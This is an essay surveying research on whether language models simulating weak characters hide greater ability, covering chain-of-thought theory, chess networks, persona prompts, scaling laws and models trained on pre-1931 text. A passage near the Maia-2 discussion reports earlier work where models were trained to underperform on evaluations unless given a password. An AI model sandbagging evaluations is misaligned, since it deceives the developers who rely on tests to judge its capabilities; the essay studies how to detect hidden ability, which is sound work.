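They also proved that a transformer that writes t tokens on an input of length n can't solve any problem that takes a Turing machine much longer than t² + n² steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. By the reduction, no character simulated in those t tokens can either. If the rollout is already much longer than the input, doubling its length roughly quadruples this limit on steps.

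The positive results depend on idealised assumptions. The numbers inside the network must become slightly more precise as the text gets longer. Attention must divide its weight evenly among the tokens it selects, and each position may attend only to earlier positions, not to itself. The network must also normalise selected parts of its internal values, which is a small change to the usual design. The upper limits hold with or without these changes. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps would probably be impractical.

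### Arithmetic, cups and repeated squaring

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for familiar mathematics. One of their tasks was to evaluate arithmetic expressions using only the remainders after division by a prime. For example, if the prime is 7, one can simplify (2 × (3 + 6) − 1) × 5 one operation at a time:

- (2 × 2 − 1) × 5
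- (4 − 1) × 5
- 3 × 5
- 1

A transformer of fixed depth provably can't give the answer directly for arithmetic expressions of every length, even if its width grows as a power of the length. The proof assumes that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve some problems that circuits of fixed depth can't, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. A transformer with five layers and a fixed width can solve expressions of every length if it writes out the steps. The difficulty is that fixed-depth circuits can't do all the arithmetic in parallel, rather than the total amount of arithmetic.

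In the experiments, transformers that answered directly mostly stayed below 60 per cent accuracy, while those trained on enough worked solutions learned to solve the problems step by step. These models also did well on inputs longer than those in training, which suggests that they had learned a procedure, not just memorised answers.

The theorem doesn't rule out a transformer doing the clerk's multiplication in one pass, because TC⁰ circuits, which have fixed depth and majority gates, can multiply two numbers of any length. If a real model fails, training may not have found the method, or the network may be too small.

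This conclusion changes if the network stores each internal number with a fixed number of bits, however long the input, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes. Without written steps, such a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates and can't multiply arbitrarily long numbers. With T written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, if its width grows with the logarithm of the input length.

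Li and colleagues tested small transformers on several tasks. One was like following five cups as someone repeatedly rearranges them. Another was to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. The transformers succeeded with slightly more than the minimum number of layers when they wrote out intermediate steps, but they needed many layers or failed when they didn't.

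These tasks differ in what they imply for large models. One can track the cups by combining the rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand rearrangements take about ten rounds, and a million take about twenty. A network with 100 layers might therefore have enough depth for any sequence that fits in its context, if it learned this method in training. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) describes a related task. Transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve it only by writing out steps, but transformers can solve it without written steps if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length.

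Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for repeated squaring with a large divisor whose factors are unknown. Finding the ten-thousandth result seems to require computing all the earlier ones, so a network with 100 layers would probably fail in a single pass, however well it was trained. Repeated squaring of this kind is a better example of a task on which even a very strong model would need to write out steps.

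*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought within TC⁰, and that transformers with unlimited chain-of-thought steps can imitate any Turing machine. These results show what a network could do with the right parameters, but not that training on human text will find those parameters.

The steps also don't have to be in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that pass their internal values through the same layers several times before writing anything. It cites a proof that these transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, with as many repetitions as the chain has steps. Simulating a reasoner might give such a network less of an advantage over answering directly, because it could do more computation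 before writing a word.

### Does the model think in order to predict people, or by predicting them?

The clerk can be right more often than the network's direct guesses without surpassing the network. Suppose the network gives the correct product directly 5 per cent of the time, while the clerk, working through more steps, gets it right 91 per cent of the time. Anyone who runs the network from the clerk's prompt also gets the right answer 91 per cent of the time. The clerk has only done better than the same network using fewer steps, so the reduction still holds.

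In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or "via predicting what a human would say". The multiplication can illustrate both. If the text is "The clerk used a calculator and got", the network has to work out the product inside a forward pass to predict the next number. If the clerk writes out each small step, the network only has to predict those steps, and nothing in the system has to represent the product until the last line.

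Christiano pointed out that steps copied from people lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons whether a person or a model follows them. For example, carrying a 6 into the next column works for the same reason in both cases.

His test with the news story can't separate the effect of human reasoning from the effect of extra computation, because a reasoned answer of 500 tokens also gives the network 500 more forward passes.

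Having a model process 500 dots before answering would give it more computation in parallel, but the dots couldn't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, because they would be the same whatever the network had worked out. In a useful chain of steps, later steps have to depend on earlier results. Human working is a convenient example of such a chain because the training text contains so much of it, although a model could in principle develop its own steps.

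Li and colleagues mention two earlier findings that suggest the form of the reasoning matters as well as its content. Models often do better when simply prompted to think step by step, and worked examples can help even when their reasoning is wrong. This fits the idea that extra serial steps are useful in themselves. But a wrong example may help only by getting the model to write out its working, and the steps it then writes may still need to be right.

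*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues that a chain of thought is "constrained imitation" of reasoning patterns from the training text, not genuine abstract reasoning. It expects models to struggle with unfamiliar problems as a result, and to produce convincing copies of bad reasoning. These concerns are sensible, but imitation and reasoning are compatible. A child who copies a teacher's method of long multiplication gets correct products for numbers the teacher never used. A model can do the same if it has learned steps that work on new problems, and Feng and colleagues' success with longer inputs suggests that this sometimes happens.

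Christiano expected models to gain less from copying human reasoning steps as they improve. In the limit, he thought, a model would be intelligent in order to predict people, and would gain only a tiny amount of extra computation from copying their steps. That seems right for short multiplications, which a better network might do in a single pass. It is less clear for repeated squaring, where extra serial steps could determine whether the model succeeds. But a very capable model wouldn't have to write the steps a person would write, so it could still outgrow human reasoning while depending on written steps. Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before reaching that limit, so he regarded the question as an empirical one.

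He also doubted that a network first works out whom to simulate and then simulates them, even if much of its ability comes from copying human thought. When it predicts the clerk's next digit, it may use a general arithmetic skill that it also uses for engineers and schoolchildren. The clerk's written steps provide a series of small problems for the network to solve with that skill, and someone else's steps might provide better ones.

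## Why does a weak simulated agent not show a weak model?

A weak simulated agent does not show that the model is weak, because a good predictor of weak people also produces their mistakes. A character can do no more than the model that runs it, so the model can do any task the character completes, but it may also be able to do tasks the character fails. If Vera the codebreaker never finds the plaintext, the same model might still find it when the prompt describes a better codebreaker.

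### The actress and the pupil

The actress in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* predicts the mistakes of the person she plays and makes them on purpose. Doing so doesn't make her as error-prone as that person.

A performer who makes many errors in a role may have the ability the character lacks, or may lack it too. Suppose the character is a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and so gets 52 − 38 = 26. An actress who can subtract and one who has the same faulty method can both play him, and the audience hears "26" from either.

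How much a wrong answer tells us depends on the prompt. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be able or unable to subtract. If the prompt is the pupil's homework, a model that can subtract might write a wrong answer 90 per cent of the time, and one that can't might do so 95 per cent of the time. After seeing a wrong answer, the tester should raise the probability that the model can't subtract from 50 to only 51 per cent. If the prompt is instead the work of a careful accountant, a model that can subtract might be wrong only 5 per cent of the time. The same wrong answer then raises the probability to 95 per cent. In general,

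odds of inability after a failure = odds before × P(failure if unable) / P(failure if able)

Someone who concludes that the model can't do a task because this character failed at it is assuming that the last probability is close to zero. That assumption is reasonable for the accountant but not for the pupil.

### Predicting people and playing well

Games make it easy to score prediction and performance separately. In a hypothetical chess position, 60 per cent of beginners take a pawn and lose their queen, while the other 40 per cent find the right retreat. A network that gives the two moves these probabilities has an average loss of 0.97 bits on a beginner's move. An expert who gives the retreat 99 per cent and the capture 1 per cent plays far better, but would have an average loss of about 4 bits when predicting beginners. Training on beginners' games would push the expert's probabilities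 towards the capture.

The Maia networks fit this pattern. Stockfish is much stronger at chess than any of them, but they are better at predicting human moves. They correctly predict even some terrible blunders, which Stockfish would almost never predict because its prediction is the move it would choose itself.

The same difference appeared in Go in 2017, when the AI company DeepMind compared two networks of the same design. One learned to predict human players' moves, and the other, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting professionals' moves but played better.

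These comparisons show that bad moves can come from good prediction. But because they involve separately trained systems, they don't show that a network playing like a beginner could play better if asked. Showing that requires getting different levels of skill from the same network.

### Simulated children

Anyone who tests a language model tests it through some character, even if only the default assistant. There are far more possible prompts than anyone can try, so a tester is unlikely to have found the one whose character does best. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) take up this idea from Janus in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, and argue that every test of a model is "a test of the examiner's skill in defining a persona" and of whether the model can simulate that persona well enough.

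Researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. The conversations followed two standard tests of whether a child understands that other people can have false beliefs. In one, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent asks where Maxi will look when he comes back. Three-year-olds often choose the drawer because they don't realize that Maxi doesn't know about the move. Most children get such questions right by four and a half. In the other test, the child finds pencils in a candy box, and the parent asks what a twin sister will expect to find there.

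Some prompts just gave the child's age. Others first had the model explain, as an expert, how children's understanding of other minds develops. A third kind left out the age and began with about a hundred lines of real conversation between a child and an adult.

Overall, older characters gave more correct answers and used more complex language. One simulated one-year-old, when asked where Maxi would look, said "Cup-cup! Choco!" Both models were highly accurate when playing six-year-olds, so their younger characters' wrong answers don't show that the models couldn't do the task. Changing the sampling temperature had no consistent effect, so those errors were probably not just random noise.

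The experiment doesn't show that the models inferred what a child of each age would believe. These tests are famous, and the researchers think it plausible that the models' training data included them. A model might simply have learned that young children say "drawer". The accuracy figures also exclude irrelevant answers, such as "I don't know". The researchers counted these separately because they might show that a character hadn't followed the conversation, rather than that it hadn't understood Maxi.

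### Experts, toddlers and cars

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, tested a wider range of characters by starting prompts with phrases like "If you were a" followed by a role. They used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and compared the model's answers as an expert in each subject with its answers as experts in related and unrelated subjects. For example, the model might answer a computer science question as a computer scientist, a physicist or a historian.

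Vicuna-13B, an open model, and ChatGPT both did best on average when simulating an expert in the right subject and worst when simulating an expert in an unrelated one. Someone who tested either model only as an expert in the wrong field would have underestimated it.

But ChatGPT did about as well when the prompt called it just a "person" or a "student" as when it played an expert in a related subject. So the clearest effect was that an unsuitable role lowered the score, not that an expert role raised it much.

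The effect was larger in another test. The researchers asked ChatGPT to describe 196 kinds of car as people of different ages would, then removed the cars' names. A separate program tried to match photographs to the descriptions. It was right about 4 per cent of the time with descriptions by a simulated two-year-old and 54.9 per cent of the time with those by a simulated 20-year-old. Guessing would be right about 0.5 per cent of the time.

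ChatGPT's parameters were the same in both cases, so the simulated toddler's score is weak evidence of what ChatGPT had learned about cars. The toddler described different cars in similar words, and the matching program could hardly distinguish them. But the test measures only how useful the descriptions are, so it doesn't show whether the network still represented the differences between the cars while writing like a toddler.

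Some of the effects had nothing to do with skill. ChatGPT described cars better when playing a man than when playing a woman, and Vicuna described birds better when playing a woman. Salewski and colleagues suggest that the characters reflect stereotypes in the training text. That is far more plausible than the idea that mentioning a woman in the prompt reduces ChatGPT's knowledge of cars.

### Changing a chess network's estimate of its players

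A network may also simulate a weak player when nobody asks it to. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) studied this in networks trained to predict the next character in the records of 16 million Lichess games. Like the ChessFormers, these networks received neither the board nor the players' ratings. The larger one had 50 million parameters in 16 layers.

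To predict a player's next move, it helps to know how good the player is. Karvonen used a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a network's internal values, to check whether the network estimated this. He fitted the probe to games between turns 25 and 35, using the players' real ratings as labels and leaving the network unchanged. The probe correctly identified whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050 in 90.5 per cent of cases. A probe of an untrained network was right 69.3 per cent of the time, so part of the score did not depend on what the network had learned.

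The probe shows that the network contains the information. To test whether the network also uses it to choose moves, Karvonen averaged the network's internal values across 2,000 games by strong players and across 2,000 by weak ones. He subtracted the weak average from the strong one to get a "skill vector", which he then added to or subtracted from the network's internal values while it played. The table shows how the larger network did against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated around 1300. Each figure comes from 5,000 games and counts a draw as half a win.

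| Start of the game | Skill vector subtracted | Unchanged | Skill vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

The unchanged network did much worse after 20 random moves than from the normal start. One explanation is that a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between very weak players, so the network predicts more weak moves. The probe supports this, as it classified 99.4 per cent of such games as the work of weak players. Adding the skill vector, with no further training, made up about half of the difference. Much of the weak play after random moves was therefore not due to a limit on the network's ability.

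The other half of the gap may arise because the network is worse at playing the strange positions that random moves produce. The vector might also help for some reason other than raising the estimate of skill. Karvonen reports the best of several settings, which may make the gain look slightly larger than it is.

In games from the normal start, adding the vector raised the score by less than three percentage points. Karvonen suggests that the network was already predicting good play, since the average rating in its training games was 1690, higher than the network could reach. Its mistakes when it played from the normal start were probably due mostly to its own limited ability, not to simulating a weak player.

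### Characters that answer too well

The actress argument works only if the model can play weak characters well, and models often play them badly. In the chocolate test, GPT-4 gave a high proportion of correct answers even when playing a one-year-old, an age at which real children are only beginning to say single words. GPT-3.5, the weaker model, followed the expected improvement with age more closely on this test. Milička and colleagues suspect that later training to make models more helpful also makes their characters too accurate. They could not check this because OpenAI had not released GPT-4's base model.

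They also give conflicting accounts of which prompts worked best. In their discussion they favour the extracts from real children's conversations, but in their abstract they single out those prompts for making GPT-4 too accurate.

Sometimes a model seemed to try to simulate a mistake but gave the correct answer instead. One simulated two-year-old correctly answered "Cupboard!", and the model added a note explaining why a child of two would get this wrong. The note said a typical two-year-old would expect Maxi to look in the cupboard because the chocolate was last left there, but the mother had last left it in the drawer. The note was right that two-year-olds fail this test, but the model didn't work out which answer would be wrong.

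Researchers have met similar problems when using language models as simulated students, for example to try out exam questions. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) cite studies suggesting that simulated beginners may keep an expert's reasoning, and that some models match a given level better than others. One of these studies, a 2026 preprint by Guo and colleagues, describes language models in its title as "too smart to be average". In another from the same year, Yuan and colleagues argue that a valid simulation has to match what a student knows. A character can sound like a beginner while drawing on knowledge that the real student lacks.

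A simulated character can match a pupil's score without making the same mistakes. The pupil with the faulty method gets 58 − 32 right, because no column requires borrowing, and gets 52 − 38 wrong. On a test where half the questions require borrowing, he scores 50 per cent. A model that plays him by making errors at random on half the questions also scores 50 per cent, but its pattern of right and wrong answers matches his on only half the questions, on average. To do better, the model has to find the pattern in his errors, which a prompt asking for "a weak student" does not contain.

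If a model usually answers questions correctly even when prompted to play a one-year-old, a wrong answer from that character is stronger evidence that the model can't answer than one would expect from the prompt. So before attributing a failure to the character, a tester should check how much the same prompt lowers the model's score on similar questions it is known to be able to answer.

### How to find unused ability

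The simplest evidence that a model has an unused ability is that it succeeds with another prompt that doesn't contain the answer. If no prompt works, researchers can use a probe to look for the relevant information inside the network. They can also train the network briefly on the task and see whether it improves faster than it would if it were learning the skill from scratch.

Jiao and colleagues used all three kinds of evidence on Maia-2, a newer network that predicts human moves at any skill level. Its input is the chess position and both players' ratings, grouped into eleven categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They collected over a million positions in which the network prefers a blunder at the lowest rating but switches to the best move at some higher rating and prefers it at every rating above that. The network could therefore find the best move in all of these positions when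 given a high enough rating. This left open whether it still represented the relevant facts about the position when playing as a beginner.

Probes trained on Maia-2's internal values detected 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, with an average accuracy of about 96 per cent. A typical probe's accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between the player ratings Maia-2 imitated, and probes trained at one rating also worked well at the others. When Maia-2 played as a beginner who overlooks a threat, its internal values still generally represented the threat.

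The design of Maia-2 makes this result less surprising. Part of the network processes the board without using the rating, which only affects what later layers do with the output. In a language model, the description of a character and the problem to solve pass through the same layers, so a weak character might change more of what the model computes. The probes also tested only for concepts about the current position, not whether the network plans several moves ahead equally well at every rating.

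A network may also contain information that has no effect on its choices, so the researchers retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal values into a choice of move and contains 8.2 per cent of the parameters. On positions not used in the training, the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. When they trained the layer only on internal values from the highest rating, it still found 80 per cent of the best moves at the low ratings. The values that Maia-2 computes while imitating a beginner therefore contain enough information to choose good moves.

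Even without retraining, amplifying the internal features linked to a concept raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings to 42.7 per cent, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3 per cent.

These results don't show that every simulated beginner contains a hidden strong player. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each of 71 concepts, using only positions where that concept mattered, so the training also taught each layer what to focus on. A layer trained on threats to knights, for example, could learn to favor moves that deal with the knight in nearly every position. On positions about other concepts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original at all but the lowest ratings. The researchers also selected positions that the network solves at high ratings, so the results don't measure how often Maia-2 has knowledge of a better move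 when it plays a bad one.

Further training can teach a skill as well as reveal one. One check is to give the same training to a similar network known to lack the skill. If that network improves just as much, the first network's improvement is not evidence of unused ability. Probes need a similar comparison, as Karvonen's untrained network shows.

These tests matter for safety because developers use evaluations to judge what a model can do. Jiao and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers prompted or trained models to underperform on evaluations, or to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A tester who tried only one prompt would have underestimated these models. But Jiao and colleagues note that their own results don't show that language models use the same mechanism as Maia-2, or that a weak answer is a deliberate attempt to hide ability.

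Without evidence from another prompt, a probe or further training, the claim that a model has hidden skill is a conjecture. Someone could use it to excuse any failure by blaming the simulated character. Repeated failures count against the claim. If one suitable prompt in 20 would bring out the ability, the chance that 100 independently chosen prompts would all fail is about 0.6 per cent. Testers tend to write similar prompts, so 100 failures are usually weaker evidence than 100 independent failures would be.

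Sometimes the simplest explanation for a weak simulated agent is that the model is weak. Vicuna did little better than guessing on high-school macroeconomics questions, even when playing an expert in the subject. Salewski and colleagues found that the choice of role made no clear difference in subjects where the model was close to guessing in every role. They concluded that the model did not know how to answer those questions well.

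## How far beyond its authors has training on text alone carried a model?

Models trained on text alone are better than the people who wrote their training text at predicting text, pooling what many people know, and a few narrow tasks, such as picking out the real abstracts in BrainBench. Nobody has shown that such a model can make a major discovery that those people could not have made. The most direct test is to train a model only on old text and ask it for something people found out later. Researchers have built such models, but so far the models are weak, and some later knowledge has leaked into their training text.

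Log loss rewards any improvement in prediction down to the entropy floor, but the reward for a deep insight can be tiny. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein explained the excess in 1915 with general relativity. Suppose a model trained on text from before 1914 somehow had his theory, and that it saved 3 bits on each of a thousand passages about Mercury. In a collection of 54 billion tokens, the average loss would fall by about 0.00000006 bits per token. The model could also get most of that saving far more easily by memorising the number 43.

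### What each increase in scale buys

Researchers summarise what training achieves in scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many trained models. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is an estimate of the entropy floor, and the other two terms are the extra loss from the network's limited size and the limited amount of text. Converted to bits per token, the fitted values are about 2.44 for E, 586 for A and 593 for B, with exponents of 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data.

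For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 586 / (70 billion)^0.34, or 0.12 bits. The data term is 593 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or 0.24 bits, so the predicted loss is about 2.79 bits. The table repeats the calculation with a tenth, ten times and a hundred times as many parameters and tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss | Gap to the floor |
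|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.26 | 0.45 | 3.15 | 0.71 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.12 | 0.24 | 2.79 | 0.36 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.06 | 0.12 | 2.62 | 0.18 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.03 | 0.06 | 2.53 | 0.09 |

Each row uses about a hundred times as much computation as the one above it and roughly halves the remaining gap. The first hundredfold increase narrows the gap by 0.36 bits per token, and the last by only 0.09.

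The remaining possible gain depends heavily on the estimate of the floor. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the same formula to data recovered from the original paper's graphs and got a floor nearly 0.2 bits higher. That difference is about as large as the improvement from the middle step in the table.

An earlier formula had no floor at all. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen published after the release of GPT-3 in 2020, used one in which the loss depends only on the computation spent in training:

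loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is measured in petaflop/s-days, and training GPT-3 took 3,640. Under this law, ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 10 per cent, a thousand times cuts it by about 28 per cent, and halving it takes nearly two million times as much. Under the formula with a floor, even unlimited size and data would cut GPT-3's loss by only about 16 per cent. The two fits used different text, so the comparison is rough, but it shows the risk of extending such a curve far beyond the models it was fitted to.

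### Are the last bits the deepest?

A small reduction in loss might still bring a large gain in ability. Gwern argues in an essay that the last fractions of a bit are the most valuable because a model learns the easy regularities first. A predictor with no information about English needs 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings that down to around 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. By about 2 bits, the sentences the model generates start to make sense, and what it still has to learn is harder.

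The essay gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that can't tell whether Janelle is "he" or "she" loses one bit on the pronoun. Averaged over the sentence's 70 or so characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Mistakes such as having a dead character speak ten sentences later add even less to the average loss. The essay suggests that people are similar, in that they mostly differ little in how well they carry out everyday actions, but one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison.

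The essay put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argued that a model which reached it would have to understand everything a person does. People probably predict less well than that. The figure is close to the lower end of Shannon's range for the entropy of English, and even the best bettor in Cover and King's experiment did much worse. The small models that beat people at predicting web text also showed that a model can match people's average loss without matching their understanding, because it can make up for poor reasoning with a very good memory for names and stock phrases.

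The same trade could continue at lower losses. Suppose a local news report of 1,000 tokens contains 30 names, dates and addresses, and a larger model saves half a bit on each because it has memorised more about the town. It also follows the report's argument better, which saves 3 bits on the one sentence where this matters. Trivia then accounts for 15 of the 18 bits saved. Oh and Linzen found that the mismatch between models and human readers on proper names grows with model size, which suggests that some of the improvement in real models also comes from memorising trivia.

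A good reply is that storing facts takes a lot of capacity. A table of every sum of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, while the method of column addition is short and also works for longer numbers. The essay describes networks as lazy: they memorise at first, and learn the general method only when the data are too varied for memorising to be worthwhile. This resembles the argument of Abreu and colleagues about when a network will learn to combine facts. The reply applies to skills that help predict many documents, such as arithmetic or keeping track of who knows what. It is much less convincing for an idea like general relativity, which would have helped predict very few pages written before 1914.

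Gwern also doubted the argument for years, comparing it to a magic trick. He thought training might need more text than exists, or models might keep absorbing literal facts without ever learning the harder skills. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. But he did not claim to know what a further drop in loss would bring, and he knew of nobody who did. A scaling law predicts the total of many small reductions in loss but doesn't show which of them come from reasoning, so one has to test the model on tasks to find out.

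### Models that stop at a certain year

A model trained only on text written before 1931 can't have read about penicillin's use in the Second World War, provided the texts are dated correctly. If it foresaw a later invention, it would have gone beyond its authors in a way that memory could not explain. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present talkie, the largest such model they knew of. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published before the end of 1930.

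In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model about half that size, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. In 2025, Göttlich and colleagues at the universities of Zurich and Cologne built Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-parameter models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *History LLMs*, written by the Zurich team for Broadstreet, describes the aims of this kind of work in Zurich and Mannheim as reconstructing what people of the past believed and forecasting elections.

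Telling a modern model to ignore what happened after a certain date is not a substitute for training a new one on text from before that date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested such instructions on forecasting questions, using the Brier score (the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better). On questions settled before their training cutoffs, models told to ignore the answers averaged 0.11. On questions settled afterwards, they averaged 0.24. Early forecasts by people on the site Metaculus scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the two sets, so the questions were about equally hard, and the models did better on the first set because they remembered the answers.

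### Keeping later text out

Later text is hard to leave out, because even a scan of an 1850 novel may carry a modern library stamp or a new introduction. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues removed such stamps, web addresses and editorial notes, and built the model's token vocabulary from the old text alone. To teach the model to answer questions without showing it modern prose, they accepted only answers made from words in a source passage from before the cutoff, plus a short list of function words.

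Some later text still got into the training data. The model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both to journals and collections that began before 1913 and continued afterward. Their later volumes were included because the archive sometimes dated a volume by the year its series started.

To measure the leakage, they asked several historical models about 1,744 events from 1700 onwards. No model gave both the correct year and correct further details for more than 0.1 per cent of the events after its cutoff. If the year didn't have to be right, the figure reached 0.9 per cent for the version of talkie trained for conversation, or about nine events out of 1,025. These low rates are only mildly reassuring, because the models recall little even about events before their cutoffs and so could miss much of what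 leaked. On the strict measure, the better version of TypewriterLM was right about 6.2 per cent of those earlier events and the conversational talkie about 34.5 per cent.

Levine and colleagues used a classifier to filter out documents containing anachronistic phrases. An earlier, smaller version of talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws of the New Deal, and the released version learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later training was another source of modern influence, because Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers and another to converse with it.

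### What the historical models foresaw

The main measurement so far is how well models predict text about events after their training cutoff. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated talkie's log loss per byte of text. The loss rose for events after the cutoff, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues found a similar rise in three historical models, beginning shortly before each cutoff, while a modern model's loss stayed roughly flat.

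These results confirm that the cutoffs work reasonably well, but they are weak evidence about foresight. A description of a moon landing may have a high loss because the astronauts' names are new, even if the model assigned a high probability to people reaching the moon. Testing whether a model can predict more than its authors could would also require comparing its forecasts with those of well-informed people from the same year, which neither project did.

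According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie predicts in conversation that a second world war is unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. These may not be the best forecasts the network could make. They are what a person writing in 1930 might have said, even though details of the war leaked into talkie's training text. Someone testing a historical model has to elicit more than an imitation of the period's typical author, just as someone testing a chess model has to elicit better play than a simulated beginner's.

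The best result on a new skill comes from programming. Levine and colleagues took models trained on text from before 1931 and showed them a few short programs in Python, a language first released in 1991. They then tested the models on a standard set of programming problems, allowing 100 attempts at each. The models did far worse than modern ones of the same design, but they solved some problems and improved slowly with scale. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places forward, and one of the models, talkie, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of how to reverse a procedure. The models still needed worked examples written by modern people, so the result is evidence that they can learn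 a new notation, not that they can invent one.

There are no results yet for actual inventions. Levine and colleagues propose testing models on Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's patent for photocopying, granted in 1942. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

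If such a model failed to find the theory of relativity today, it might only be because it was a poor model. Machine transcription of old print is full of errors, and in one experiment training on it was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on the same texts transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. TypewriterLM answered 27.9 per cent of a set of harder school science questions correctly, about the same as the largest version of GPT-2 from 2019. A model that struggles with school science would not find relativity, so its failure would tell us almost nothing about whether a better model trained on the same books could.

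A success would also need careful interpretation. If researchers sample a million answers and pick the one that resembles Einstein's theory, much of the success comes from their own knowledge of the theory. The same problem arises if they choose among many prompts. A convincing test would fix the prompt and the number of attempts in advance, and have someone search the training text for any trace of the discovery.

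### Predicting what happens next

Models with recent cutoffs are stronger, and new questions about the future arise every day. The evidence for superhuman foresight is weak here too. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, the models scored 0.24 on questions settled after their cutoffs, about as good as early human forecasts. But both did little better than answering 50 per cent every time, which gives 0.25 on the usual version of the Brier score.

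*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave models relevant scientific knowledge from before their cutoffs and asked about later developments. The information helped, but the models still fell well short, especially in predicting when things would happen and by what mechanism. Models did better on BrainBench, where they only had to choose between two finished abstracts.

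Economists have tried to isolate the effect of the cutoff. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) compared models with strict cutoffs to ordinary modern ones on estimates of economic growth made before the official figures came out. Neither reading the text nor remembering later outcomes gave a detectable advantage, but with only 50 quarters of data, the test could have missed one. The models with strict cutoffs were also small, so any difference from the modern ones could have come from their size.

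Some people expect this to change quickly. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* reports that the writer Scott Alexander will concede he was wrong if AI forecasters have not far surpassed the best human ones within a year or two. Its author struggles to put the chance of wildly superhuman forecasting soon above 15 per cent, despite arguing that human text sets no clear ceiling. Even if AI forecasters did surpass the best humans, that would not show how much training on text contributed, because forecasting systems can search for news and have usually had further training.

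### Is human data running out?

One of Silver and Sutton's arguments in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* is that most of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong agent has been used or soon will be. They say progress from human data alone is visibly slowing. They propose that agents generate their own data by acting in the world, which would yield more and better data as the agents improve.

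The scaling law with a data term makes their worry concrete. For the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a data term of 0.12 bits, which means that even a network of unlimited size trained on that text would have a loss 0.12 bits above the floor. Only more or better text could reduce that gap. But this limit comes from the amount of text, not the intelligence of the people who wrote it, so ten times as much writing by the same people would shrink the gap.

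Silver and Sutton also object to how developers judge a model's work. If a person rates a recipe only by reading it, an agent trained on those ratings can't learn that a strange-looking recipe tastes wonderful. They want rewards to come from results, such as how the cake turns out. This is a strong objection to training on human approval, but a weaker one to training on text prediction, because the text includes plenty of reports by people who tried such recipes.

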